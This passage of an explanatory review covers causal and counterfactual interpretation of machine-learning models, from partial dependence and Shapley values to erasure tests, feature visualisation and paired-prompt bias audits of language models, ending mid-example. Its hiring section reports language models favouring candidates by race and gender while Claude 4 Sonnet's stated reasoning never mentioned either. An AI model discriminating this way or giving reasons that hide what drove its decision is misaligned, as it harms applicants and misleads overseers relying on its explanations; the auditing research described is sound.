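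| No exercise | 200 | 300 | 75 | 15% |

A perfect model predicts a stroke risk of 7.5% for people who exercise and 15% for the rest, so changing the exercise field for an inactive person halves the prediction. But if all 500 inactive people took up exercise, 200 of them would still have the condition, and the expected number of strokes in the group would still be 75. The model would then predict half that number, so it would no longer be accurate.

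Exercise may also lower a person's BMI, so someone who takes it up may change two inputs, while an analyst who edits the exercise field changes only one. Tull and colleagues call it a category mistake, not a fault in LIME, to treat the model's response to that edit as the effect of exercise, because nobody trained the model to answer questions about interventions.

### When partial dependence is a causal effect

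Sometimes the two kinds of question have the same answer. Zhao and Hastie noticed that the formula for partial dependence, which averages the model's output over the other features, is the same as one that Pearl published in 1993 for estimating causal effects from observational records. With X for the feature of interest, R for the other features and Y for the real outcome, Pearl's back-door adjustment is

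E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ E[Y | X = x, R = r] · P(R = r).

Here do(X = x) means setting X to x in the world, not in a data file. A well-trained model's output f(x, r) usually estimates E[Y | X = x, R = r]. If the estimate is exact, the right-hand side equals the partial dependence.

The adjustment is valid if R satisfies the back-door criterion. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, a back-door path is a route from X to Y, along arrows in either direction, that starts with an arrow pointing into X, such as exercise ← heart condition → stroke. These paths can produce an association between X and Y that isn't due to an effect of X. The criterion requires R to contain no direct or indirect effects of X and to block every back-door path.

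Holding a common cause constant blocks a path that runs through it. A collider, a variable with two of the path's arrows pointing into it, blocks the path by default, but holding the collider or one of its effects constant removes that block.

Zhao and Hastie applied this to air pollution in the Boston housing records. They assumed that pollution doesn't cause any of the other features, such as crime or the age of the houses, and that those features block all back-door paths. The partial dependence plots from three learning algorithms suggested that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration is fairly high, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal, since a common cause missing from the records could also produce it.

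### How the assumptions fail

The stroke model fails because R doesn't include the heart condition. The partial dependence on exercise falls by 7.5 percentage points, while the true effect is zero.

The criterion also fails when X affects other features. In the Boston records, houses farther from the employment centres cost more, but the curves from a random forest slope the other way. Zhao and Hastie argue that location is unlikely to be an effect of the other features, so the raw trend reflects its total effect, including any effect through crime. The model's curves hold crime and the other features constant, so they show only the direct effect. On this reading, buyers will pay more to live near the centres if everything else is equal, although the difference is substantial only at very short distances. More generally, *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots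 show natural direct effects, in which all the other features keep the values they had before the intervention. Its alternative, the total dependence plot, lets those features respond, which requires a causal model of them.

A model that leaves out an effect can be dangerous. Zhao and Hastie recall a 2015 study in which a learning algorithm predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. Hospital policy sent the patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. If a hospital used the prediction to send them home, they would lose the treatment that had lowered their risk.

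Even with the right features, f may be a poor estimate of the expected outcome, especially for combinations of feature values that are rare in the data. When Zhao and Hastie studied the fuel economy of 398 car models, acceleration had a small effect under all three algorithms, but the shape of the effect differed.

### Finding direct causes

In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) ask when a difference in partial dependence between the two values of a yes-or-no feature means that the feature is a direct cause of the outcome. This is a weaker question than how large the effect is. Such a difference doesn't always mean the feature is a cause. For example, a model may predict more drownings when someone raises the figure for ice cream sales, even though ice cream sales don't cause drownings.

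They prove that, under four conditions, the difference is nonzero for direct causes and zero for other features. The outcome must not cause any of the features, no relevant variable may be missing, the model must reproduce the conditional probabilities exactly, and the independences in the data must match those in the causal graph. The analyst doesn't need to know which features cause which. However, a zero is weaker evidence than the theorem suggests, because effects in different cases can cancel, as they did for the lender who approved applicants with a job or a car but not both.

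Missing variables produce false leads. Suppose the records of a cancer study omit smoking but include stained fingers, which the model uses as a proxy. They also include whether a person works with dye, which stains fingers but has no effect on cancer. Among people with stained fingers, dye workers are less likely to smoke, so the model predicts less cancer for them. Cheng and colleagues prove that an analyst can detect this kind of false lead, because dye work on its own is statistically independent of cancer. Checking for independence does not detect some other kinds, though the researchers report that these were rare in their experiments. They rule out a causal reading altogether if a missing cause has no direct cause or effect among the features.

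### Counterfactual explanations

A lender can also explain a refusal by describing a similar application that it would have approved. This counterfactual explanation is the input x′ closest to the actual input x, as measured by a distance d(x, x′), for which f(x′) is the desired output. The analyst has to choose d, and different choices can give different explanations. In an example that Tull and colleagues adapt, the model uses age, salary, capital, number of open loans and number of pets. The bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with £5,000 more salary and two pets.

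Researchers often describe these explanations as counterfactuals in Pearl's sense, but Tull and colleagues dispute this. Pearl's counterfactuals concern what would have happened to the same person if one thing had been different. To calculate one, an analyst infers the person's background circumstances from the facts, sets the chosen variable to its new value, and works out what follows. This requires equations for how the features affect each other, which f doesn't contain.

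Suppose a simpler bank lends to anyone whose salary and capital add up to at least £45,000. An applicant with a salary of £30,000 and capital of £10,000 is £5,000 short, so the explanation is that she needed a salary of £35,000. Now suppose a person's capital equals half their salary plus an amount u that depends on their circumstances. Her u must be −£5,000. With a salary of £35,000, her capital would have been £12,500, so a smaller raise would have been enough. Or suppose she could have earned £5,000 more only by moving to another city, at a cost of £3,000. Her total would then have been £42,000, and the bank would still have refused her.

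The raise would not have produced the input in the explanation, a salary of £35,000 and capital of £10,000, in either case. Tull and colleagues show that whether one change can produce x′ depends on the causal relations among the features, particularly whether the changed feature affects any others. The explanation is still true of the program, which would approve that input, but it is unreliable as a plan for the applicant. She also can't change some features, such as her age.

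An applicant can also exploit the model by buying two pets to get the loan, but this doesn't make her more likely to repay it. Tull and colleagues point out that loan examples are confusing because the bank actually uses the model to decide. The model's relation between pets and approval is therefore a fact about the world, but it is not the relation between pets and default.

### Causal Shapley values

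Some researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into the explanation. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use the value function

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

where the intervention takes place in the world. Absent features change if the features in S cause them and otherwise keep their usual distribution. Janzing and colleagues intervene only on the program's inputs, so for them the absent features never respond.

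Suppose f = βx₂, so the model ignores x₁. Both features average zero, and the average of x₂ among cases with a given x₁ is αx₁. If x₁ causes x₂, as the season causes the temperature, then setting x₁ shifts x₂, and v({1}) = αβx₁. Since v({2}) and v({1, 2}) both equal βx₂, the credit for x₁ is

½(αβx₁ − 0) + ½(βx₂ − βx₂) = ½αβx₁,

which leaves βx₂ − ½αβx₁ for x₂. If a common cause produces the dependence instead, setting x₁ has no effect on x₂. Then v({1}) is 0, x₁ gets no credit and x₂ gets all of βx₂. The causal rule therefore agrees with the conditional rule for the chain and with the ordinary interventional rule for the common cause. Neither of those rules can tell the two structures apart, because the data distribution and the model are the same in both.

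Heskes and colleagues illustrate the chain with bicycle hire on two days at 13°C, one in autumn and one in winter. Suppose the yearly average is 10°C, autumn days average 15°C and winter days 4°C, and the model predicts 100 more hires for each extra degree. It then predicts 300 more hires than average on both days.

| Day | Season, causal rule | Temperature, causal rule | Season, interventional rule | Temperature, interventional rule |
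|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | +250 | +50 | 0 | +300 |
| Winter | −300 | +600 | 0 | +300 |

The causal credits reflect that 13°C is cool for autumn and warm for winter. All of the season's credit is an indirect effect through the temperature.

An asymmetric version considers only the orders in which causes come before their effects, which doubles the season's credit. Its credits can also change sharply for no good reason. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features, x₁ and x₂, is 1. When the output is 1, each feature normally gets a credit of ¼. If an analyst adds a causal arrow of zero strength from x₁ to x₂, the asymmetric credits become 0 for x₁ and ½ for x₂.

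Causal Shapley values still explain the prediction, not the outcome. If an inactive person in the stroke example took up exercise, her predicted risk would fall from 15% to 7.5% and the values would attribute the drop to exercise, but her actual risk would stay the same. Knowing how the features affect each other doesn't correct for a heart condition that makes the model's link between exercise and strokes misleading.

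### Collider bias and cc-Shapley

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, replace the prediction with the outcome itself. Their example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. With C for the carbohydrates eaten and Y = 1 for diabetes, which 15% of patients have, the glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise.

Breakfast has no effect on diabetes, but both raise the reading G, which makes G a collider. By the paper's formula, a patient with a reading of 135 has about a 98% chance of diabetes if carbohydrate intake C was 40, 66% if it was 60, and 7% if it was 80. Diabetes becomes less likely as C rises because a large breakfast can account for the high reading. Shapley values based on conditional averages of Y therefore give high carbohydrate intake negative credit, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes.

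Their remedy, short for "causal context", treats the feature under study differently from the rest. The contribution of feature Xⱼ in the context of the features S is

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

and they average it over contexts with the usual Shapley weights. They observe the feature under study but set the others. Setting G by hand breaks its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so C then carries no information about Y and gets zero credit. Glucose keeps its credit, and knowing C still helps, because it makes the reading more informative. Setting every feature would go too far. Neither breakfast nor the reading causes diabetes, so both would get zero.

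The researchers also generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each and measured how a second feature changed the coefficient of the first. When the second feature was mainly a collider, conditioning on it usually changed the coefficient a lot, while intervening on it made almost no difference. In a simulation where high BMI raised the risk of diabetes, ordinary Shapley values gave high BMI a negative credit, and cc-Shapley gave it a positive one. In measurements of eight proteins, the ordinary credits for the protein PKC were mixed or negative, although PKC alone had a slight positive association with the target protein. The cc-Shapley credits reflected that positive association. The protein result is weaker evidence than the simulations because nobody knows the correct credits.

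cc-Shapley can give zero credit to a feature that the model uses. An accurate diabetes model, for example, would rely heavily on C to correct the glucose reading, and an auditor would want to know that. The credits also don't have to add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and the method requires two new models for every feature and context.

### What the analyst has to know first

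To use causal Shapley values, an analyst must know whether dependent features cause each other or share a common cause, although Heskes and colleagues provide a version for analysts who know this only in part. cc-Shapley requires a causal graph that also includes the outcome and leaves out no common cause. Given the graph, the analyst can often estimate the strength of each relation from data.

Getting the causal graph from data is harder. Martin and Haufe recovered it for their linear systems with an algorithm that worked only because the noise wasn't normally distributed. The method in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) allows for hidden common causes and assumes that the model's output doesn't cause the features. It sorts features into causes, possible causes and non-causes of the model's output, not of the outcome in the world.

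*A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models* (2020) notes that observational data alone also cannot verify or refute the back-door criterion. Zhao and Hastie therefore treat partial dependence plots as a source of causal hypotheses, which researchers should test with a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study. For the stroke model, that could mean a trial that randomly assigns people to an exercise programme.

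## What do erased and synthetic inputs show that natural examples do not?

In a table of loan applicants, an analyst can overwrite one column with another plausible value. A photograph is harder to edit this way because it has thousands of pixels and no pixel value means "nothing here". Researchers who study image and text models therefore make cruder changes. They erase part of an input to see whether the output depends on it, or build an input from scratch to find what activates a unit inside the network. Both methods can separate things that always occur together in natural data, but the resulting inputs are often very different from anything in the model's training data.

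### Blanking pixels and deleting words

Attribution methods for images give each pixel an importance score. To check the scores, researchers often blank the highest-scoring pixels by giving them a uniform colour and run the classifier again. With text, they delete a word or replace it with a placeholder. If f(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to its original answer y, the importance of word i is

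f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i).

A large drop suggests that the erased part mattered. But a picture full of grey holes is unlike any training picture, so the model may fail because of the holes rather than the missing content.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured both effects in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. (This is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker of the permutation studies.) Their ResNet-50 classifiers, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, had an average accuracy of 76.68%. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average colour reduced accuracy to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images erased in the same way classified 63.53% of the erased test images correctly.

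The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held enough information for an accuracy of 63.53%. The original network's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points, and the missing information can explain at most 13 of them. The other 63 arose because that network had never learned to classify such images. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a random tenth of them still gives a rough version of the image.

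### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned this procedure into a test of attribution methods called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". An attribution method ranks the pixels of every training and test image. The researchers replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour, train five new networks on the altered images and record their accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall faster than it does when the pixels are chosen at random.

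They ran the test on ImageNet and on sets of bird and food photographs. Three common methods, which all use the gradient (the rate at which the output changes with each pixel), did worse than random erasure. The same three had appeared to work when the model was not retrained, because accuracy collapsed whichever pixels were erased. Two methods that combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did far better than random. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. For three of the methods, including two that Hooker and colleagues had tested, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone.

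A bad ROAR score does not prove that a method misdescribes the original network. The pattern of blanks depends on the picture, so a new network might recognise a bird from a bird-shaped hole. The new network can also use information that the original ignored. Suppose the right answer is z, and a model receives three features that share some noise η:

x₁ = z + η, x₂ = 2z + η, x₃ = η.

On its own, x₃ carries no information about z, but a model that computes (x₂ − x₃)/2 uses x₃ to cancel the noise and gets z exactly. If an analyst sets x₃ to 0, the model's output becomes z + η/2. If she instead retrains without x₃, the new model can compute x₂ − x₁, which also equals z. Retraining therefore gives x₃ an importance of zero, although the original model relied on it.

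Hooker and colleagues ran a demonstration on artificial data with 16 features. Only four carry information about the label, but all 16 share a source of noise. The researchers removed features in the order of what should be the worst possible ranking, with the twelve uninformative features at the top. Accuracy fell quickly when they did this without retraining the model, but with retraining it held until all twelve were gone. They treat the early fall as an error of the test without retraining. However, a least-squares model gives weight to the twelve features because they help cancel the noise, so removing them does damage that model.

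### Questions reduced to one word

Deleting words can also expose a fault in the model that ordinary test questions miss. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They expected the important words to remain. In one case, the model read a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When the researchers had cut the question down to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

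They applied this procedure, called input reduction, to three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about a picture, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The shortened questions and sentences averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. People who saw them did much worse than people who saw the originals, scoring 32 rather than 81 out of 100 on questions about a paragraph, and 41% rather than 76% on questions about a picture. When shown a reduced input next to one with words removed at random, people chose each almost equally often.

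In one reduction, a paragraph says that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford, and the question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. "Broncos" is removed first because the model's confidence depends on it least. From then on, nobody could tell which team the question is about, but the model keeps answering "Stanford University" with high confidence. This one deletion shows that the team's name hardly affects the model's answer. A researcher could confirm this with a normal question by replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers", which changes the right answer to San Jose State.

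Feng and colleagues attribute the results to overconfidence. Nothing in training rewards the model for being unsure about a meaningless question. They therefore fine-tuned each model to spread its probability evenly over the possible answers on reduced inputs while still answering normal ones. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. The average length of a reduced question about a paragraph rose from 2.3 words to 5.0, but on the other two tasks the average length rose by less than one word. Because input reduction searches for short inputs that keep the answer, it proves that such inputs exist, but not that the model would be equally confident about a random fragment.

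### When the erased input has no learned answer

An importance score compares the model's output on the original input with its output on the erased one, so it is only as meaningful as the second output. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates this with BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often fine-tune for classification. If someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with the placeholder MASK, the erased input is the same for every word. That input never occurs in the training data, so the output for it depends mostly on the model's initial weights and on choices such as the learning rate.

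Two copies of this model could both give "excellent" a 95% chance of being positive, while one gives MASK a 90% chance and the other gives it 20%. The importance of "excellent" would then be 0.05 in the first copy and 0.75 in the second, even though both have learned the same thing about the word.

Hase and colleagues disagree with part of the usual argument for retraining. For a single trained model, they say, replacing the features is clearly what caused the drop in confidence. They object instead that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, and a score that depends on the random seed does not.

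The researchers compared five ways of removing words: substituting the placeholder, cutting the words out and closing the gap, replacing their internal vectors with zeros, blocking the network from attending to them, and infilling. In infilling, a second language model proposes replacements, and the researchers average the classifier's predictions over them. They removed the same random words with each method and measured how often the model was still right. The placeholder and blocked attention kept accuracy highest, while infilling was regularly more than 10 percentage points below the better of the two.

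This is surprising because infilling estimates the conditional average, and no other method could be more accurate if both models' probabilities were correct. The poor result is therefore evidence against the models that produced the estimate, not against the conditional average. It also shows that natural-looking text does not guarantee a better prediction.

Hase and colleagues address this by making erased inputs familiar to the model. During training, they pair each text with a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5% to 50% of its words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on normal text by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on erased text by up to 22.9 points. After this training, how the words were removed made almost no difference.

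The training also changed the explanations. For SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that Feng and colleagues had also used, the researchers tried many random subsets of the words and kept the one that best preserved the model's confidence. On average, the best subsets raised the model's confidence by 1.5 points after ordinary training but lowered it by 15.4 points after the new training. Short fragments had therefore seemed to explain predictions completely partly because the ordinary model was overconfident about fragments. But the new training produces a different model, so it can't repair explanations of a model already in use.

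### Three questions about a missing part

A classifier might recognise dogs by their heads, even though the rest of the body would be enough to identify a dog. The methods then give different results when a researcher removes the head from a photograph.

| Method | What it measures | Likely result for the dog's head |
|---|---|---|
| Blanking | This model's response to a picture with a blank patch | A large drop, part of which may be due to the patch |
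| Infilling | What the head adds, for this model, to what the rest of the picture implies | Little change, because the infilling model paints in another dog's head |
| Retraining | Whether a new model can manage without heads | Little change, because the new model uses the body |

Only blanking shows that the classifier uses the head, just as only ordinary permutation identified the field that the lender's model used. However, the size of the drop is unreliable. A researcher could instead paste in a cat's head. The picture would still be strange, but it would test the effect of replacing the dog's head with a specific alternative rather than removing it.

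### Building an image that excites a unit

Erasing starts from a natural input. A researcher who doesn't know what a unit responds to can instead let the network generate the input. A unit here is a single neuron or a feature map, a group of neurons that look for the same pattern at different places in the image. Let a(x) be the unit's activation on image x. The method, known as activation maximisation or feature visualisation, works as follows:

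1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Calculate how a(x) would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker.
3. Change all the pixels a little in the direction that increases a(x).
4. Repeat until the activation stops rising.

On its own, this tends to produce images that look like noise, so researchers add a penalty R(x) for unnatural features such as sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. They then maximise a(x) − λR(x), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The resulting image depends on the penalty as well as the network.

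The alternative is to run the network on a large collection of photographs and look at the ones with the highest activation. Both methods look for the maximum of the same function, but this one searches only the collected photographs instead of all possible images.

Natural examples can't separate features that always occur together. Suppose a unit responds to black and white stripes, and zebras are the only striped things in the collection. The top photographs all show zebras on grass, so they don't show whether the unit responds to stripes, to zebras or to large animals on grassland. An optimised image that contains stripes but no animal would settle the question. However, synthetic images can also excite responses that never occur in use. The optimised image might have a contrast that no photograph has, and the unit might be responding to that contrast.

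### Which images help people predict a unit

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well optimised and natural images help people predict what excites a feature map in Inception V1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Participants saw either optimised or natural reference images for a feature map, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. One photograph came from those with the highest activations and the other from those with the lowest.

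Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% of the time with natural ones, where guessing would give 50%. With natural images, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. With only one reference image, accuracy was 65% for optimised images and 73% for natural ones. Experts did no better than lay people. Natural images also helped participants more on feature maps that the researchers had picked because their optimised images were easy to interpret.

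Borowski and colleagues included the natural images as a simple baseline and argue that visualisation methods should at least beat it. The result is strong evidence in favour of natural examples for predicting responses to ordinary photographs. But the test can't detect the zebra mistake, because someone who believed that the striped unit responds to zebras would still choose the right photograph every time, as long as the test photographs came from the same collection. The test would have to include a striped shirt or a zebra crossing to reveal the mistake.

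### How the network processes an optimised image

An optimised image can activate a unit strongly even if the network processes it differently from natural images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) looked for this in Inception V1, using the units in its last layer because each stands for a known class, such as cats. For the cat unit, they recorded the activations in every earlier layer for photographs of cats, photographs of other things and the unit's optimised image, then measured how similar those activations were. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is that between photographs of different classes.

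Over the first two-thirds of the network, the optimised images scored about 0, meaning that the optimised cat image was no more similar to cat photographs than pizza photographs were. The similarity increased only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the optimised images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

Some difference is harmless, since an optimised image may lack a photograph's textures and backgrounds. But the difference extended into middle layers that earlier researchers had described as responding to parts of objects. The optimised image still shows that this input strongly excites the cat unit, but it is poor evidence that cats in photographs excite the unit in the same way. In another experiment, the researchers altered networks so that the optimised images showed something unrelated to the units' behaviour on photographs, with little or no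 change in accuracy. One of their methods worked because optimised images usually produce much higher activations than any photograph does.

They also ask what an analyst can infer about a unit if she knows exactly which inputs give its highest and lowest activations. Take two units that each receive two numbers between 0 and 1:

a(x₁, x₂) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and b(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂.

Two functions can both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so a perfect visualisation of these extremes would be the same for both. Yet at (1, 0), one function can return 0.9 and the other 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues prove more generally that, for an arbitrary neural network, knowing the two extremes does not guarantee a better prediction of the output for another input than guessing halfway between them, even if the analyst also knows that the output never falls when an input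 rises.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the 82% accuracy of Borowski and colleagues' participants. They had to judge only photographs near the two extremes, and real units may be more regular than the worst case. The same limit applies to natural examples if an analyst looks only at the top ones, but she can easily look at photographs with medium activations too. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining the images with other methods such as dataset examples.

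### One neuron with several apparent meanings

Natural examples can also mislead people. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets or briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these datasets would have had a clear and plausible interpretation of the neuron that did not fit the other two.

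The researchers collected about 625,000 sentences from four datasets and had pairs of annotators look for patterns in groups of ten, without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the groups made up of the sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random groups. But neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Random directions, which mix all 768 neurons of the layer with random weights, gave patterns 82% of the time. A clear pattern among the sentences that most activate a neuron is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has a special meaning.

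Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset fills its own region of the space. In any direction, some sentence in a dataset lies farthest out, and its neighbours, which are about the same subject, often have high activations too. The top ten sentences may then share a subject that has little to do with the direction. In another dataset, the farthest sentence is about something else. The annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns, which suggests that they imagined some of those patterns.

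Their main advice is to test an interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) takes a similar approach, using examples from The Pile, a large collection of many kinds of text. For each neuron it studies, the top examples came from at least two parts of the collection. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activation in only one kind of text. More datasets help only if they distinguish between the competing interpretations, which they can't do if the features occur together in all of them.

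Researchers can build text to separate such features, but random word combinations have the same weakness as optimised images. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) warns that synthetic strings of several words are often ungrammatical. A neuron may then respond to something accidental, such as repetition, rather than to the concept the researcher has in mind.

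### Writing inputs to test an interpretation

A safer approach is to form a hypothesis from natural examples and then write sensible inputs that could refute it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Monosemanticity* with Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They studied features, which here are directions in the model's activations, not parts of its input. They found these features by training a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a list of millions.

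One feature was active on a Python program in which someone had misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". The feature could have represented Python errors, spelling mistakes or coding mistakes in general. The researchers wrote the same error in two other programming languages, and the feature was active there too, so it wasn't specific to Python. It was not active when they put the misspelling in an English sentence, so it didn't represent spelling mistakes in general. It was also active on code that divided by zero, which contained no misspelling. They concluded that the feature represents a broad range of errors in code, though probably not every kind. These inputs were artificial, but a programmer or a careless writer might have produced any of them.

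For each of four features, Templeton and colleagues also took about 1,000 activations, from weak to strong, and had another language model rate how well the text matched the feature's proposed meaning. Text with strong activations matched well, but weaker activations were less specific to that meaning. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

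The same features responded to images, although the autoencoder had learned them only from activations on text. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, was active on pictures of the bridge, so its interpretation held on data far outside the autoencoder's training distribution. This is less surprising given that the language model itself can process both text and images and may represent a bridge similarly in each. Templeton and colleagues see the result as a reason for optimism that interpretations will hold in new situations, but they call the observation very preliminary. They chose the four features for their straightforward meanings, so the examples don't show how often a feature learned from text keeps its meaning on images.

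## How should the prompts and reasoning of a language model be varied?

An investigator can change one fact in a prompt (the text given to a language model) and still have text that a person might have written. It is much harder to edit the pixels of an image and keep it realistic. Researchers edit text this way to test whether a model treats job applicants differently because of their names, or whether one sentence of its reasoning leads to its final decision. Even when the edited text looks ordinary, the edit can change more than the investigator intended.

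### Two prompts that differ in a name

Suppose a model screens job applications and answers yes or no to an interview. An investigator writes two prompts that are identical except for the applicant's name. With a and b for the names, r for the rest of the résumé and c for the surrounding instructions, the pair measures

Δ(r, c) = P(yes | a, r, c) − P(yes | b, r, c).

Only the name differs, so it must cause any gap beyond sampling noise, which would not follow in a comparison of real applicants. But Δ describes one résumé with one set of instructions. Averaging Δ over many résumés gives the difference between two points on a partial dependence plot, and this average still applies only to the instructions c.

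Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, show how much c can matter. They changed the names on real IT résumés to suggest different races and genders, and every prompt told the model not to discriminate. In short prompts like those of earlier studies, the interview rates of Black and White candidates differed by about 2 percentage points or less for four open models. When they added a real company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. Across all models and prompts, gaps reached about 12 points and consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

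Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta and asked for a plain yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the phrases about diversity from Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted those phrases.

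The same preference can also look large in one context and small in another, depending on the starting probability. Suppose a name adds 0.4 to the log odds of an interview. That raises a 50% chance to 60%, but a 2% chance to only 3%. If a model rejects every candidate, a pair of prompts can't reveal any preference it may have. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the top-10% instruction, so Karvonen and Marks had to replace it with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

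To learn how a hiring system will treat applicants, one should therefore build the pairs from prompts like those the system will receive, and vary their wording. Karvonen and Marks came closer to this than earlier studies did, but their prompts typically lacked a detailed job description.

### What else the edit changes

Comparing a pair of prompts measures the effect of the edited words, which may differ from the effect of the attribute the investigator has in mind. A name, for example, can suggest age, class or nationality as well as race. Karvonen and Marks also tested anonymised résumés with one added line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, both historically Black, to signal Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory to signal White ones. Models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

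The researchers matched the colleges by region and academic standing, but they acknowledge that a college can signal prestige or academic focus as well as race. Morehouse, unlike Emory, is also a men's college. Their best evidence that race was responsible is that the gap shrank when they altered the models' activations along a race-associated direction they had found using a separate dataset. An investigator without access to the activations can use many different edits that share the attribute of interest and little else. If dozens of names and several colleges all move the decision the same way, a peculiarity of one name is an unlikely explanation.

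Reading a model's stated reasons cannot replace comparing its decisions on paired prompts. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet reasoned before each decision and chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 points more often. Changing the demographic signal reversed its decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning about those résumés never mentioned race or gender.

### Text as evidence about its source

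The context matters partly because of how language models learn. People write text for reasons that the text often doesn't state, such as what they know, what they want and where they work. Write θ for these unstated facts. An ideal predictor of text would use the words so far to infer θ, and then use θ to predict the next word:

P(next | text) = Σ P(next | text, θ) · P(θ | text).

The investigator sets the text of the prompt, but the language model still conditions on it. Adding Meta's name to a prompt doesn't change the applicant, but in the training text that name appeared alongside particular standards, writing styles and kinds of candidate, any of which may affect the prediction. The lender's model didn't have this problem, because overwriting the car field didn't change how it used the other field.

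Inferring θ is reasonable when the writer knew θ. It goes wrong when the model wrote the text itself, because the model had to guess. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, explain this with a statistician who observes a number x₁ and updates her beliefs about an unknown θ. She then draws a simulated value x₂ from her own model. This value tells her nothing new about θ, because it only reflects what she already believed. But suppose the source of the data waits for x₂ and uses it to produce a new observation, x₃. She now needs x₂ to interpret x₃, but she mustn't treat x₂ itself as evidence. Her updated belief should be proportional to

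p(θ) · p(x₁ | θ) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, θ).

Ordinary conditioning would include another factor, p(x₂ | x₁, θ), as if the source had generated x₂. Leaving it out treats x₂ as an intervention.

### How a guess becomes false confidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) applies the argument to models that learn by imitating experts. In its example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model that learns from records of the expert correctly predicts that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize.

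If the model chooses without being told where the prize is, it picks each box with probability ½. If it then conditions on its choice as though the expert had made it, it predicts with certainty that it will find the prize. If it instead treats the choice as an intervention, the probability of finding the prize stays at ½, which is correct.

The second example has five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best but chooses it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that imitates this expert initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to machine 3 being the best. Suppose the model picks machine 3 and wins nothing.

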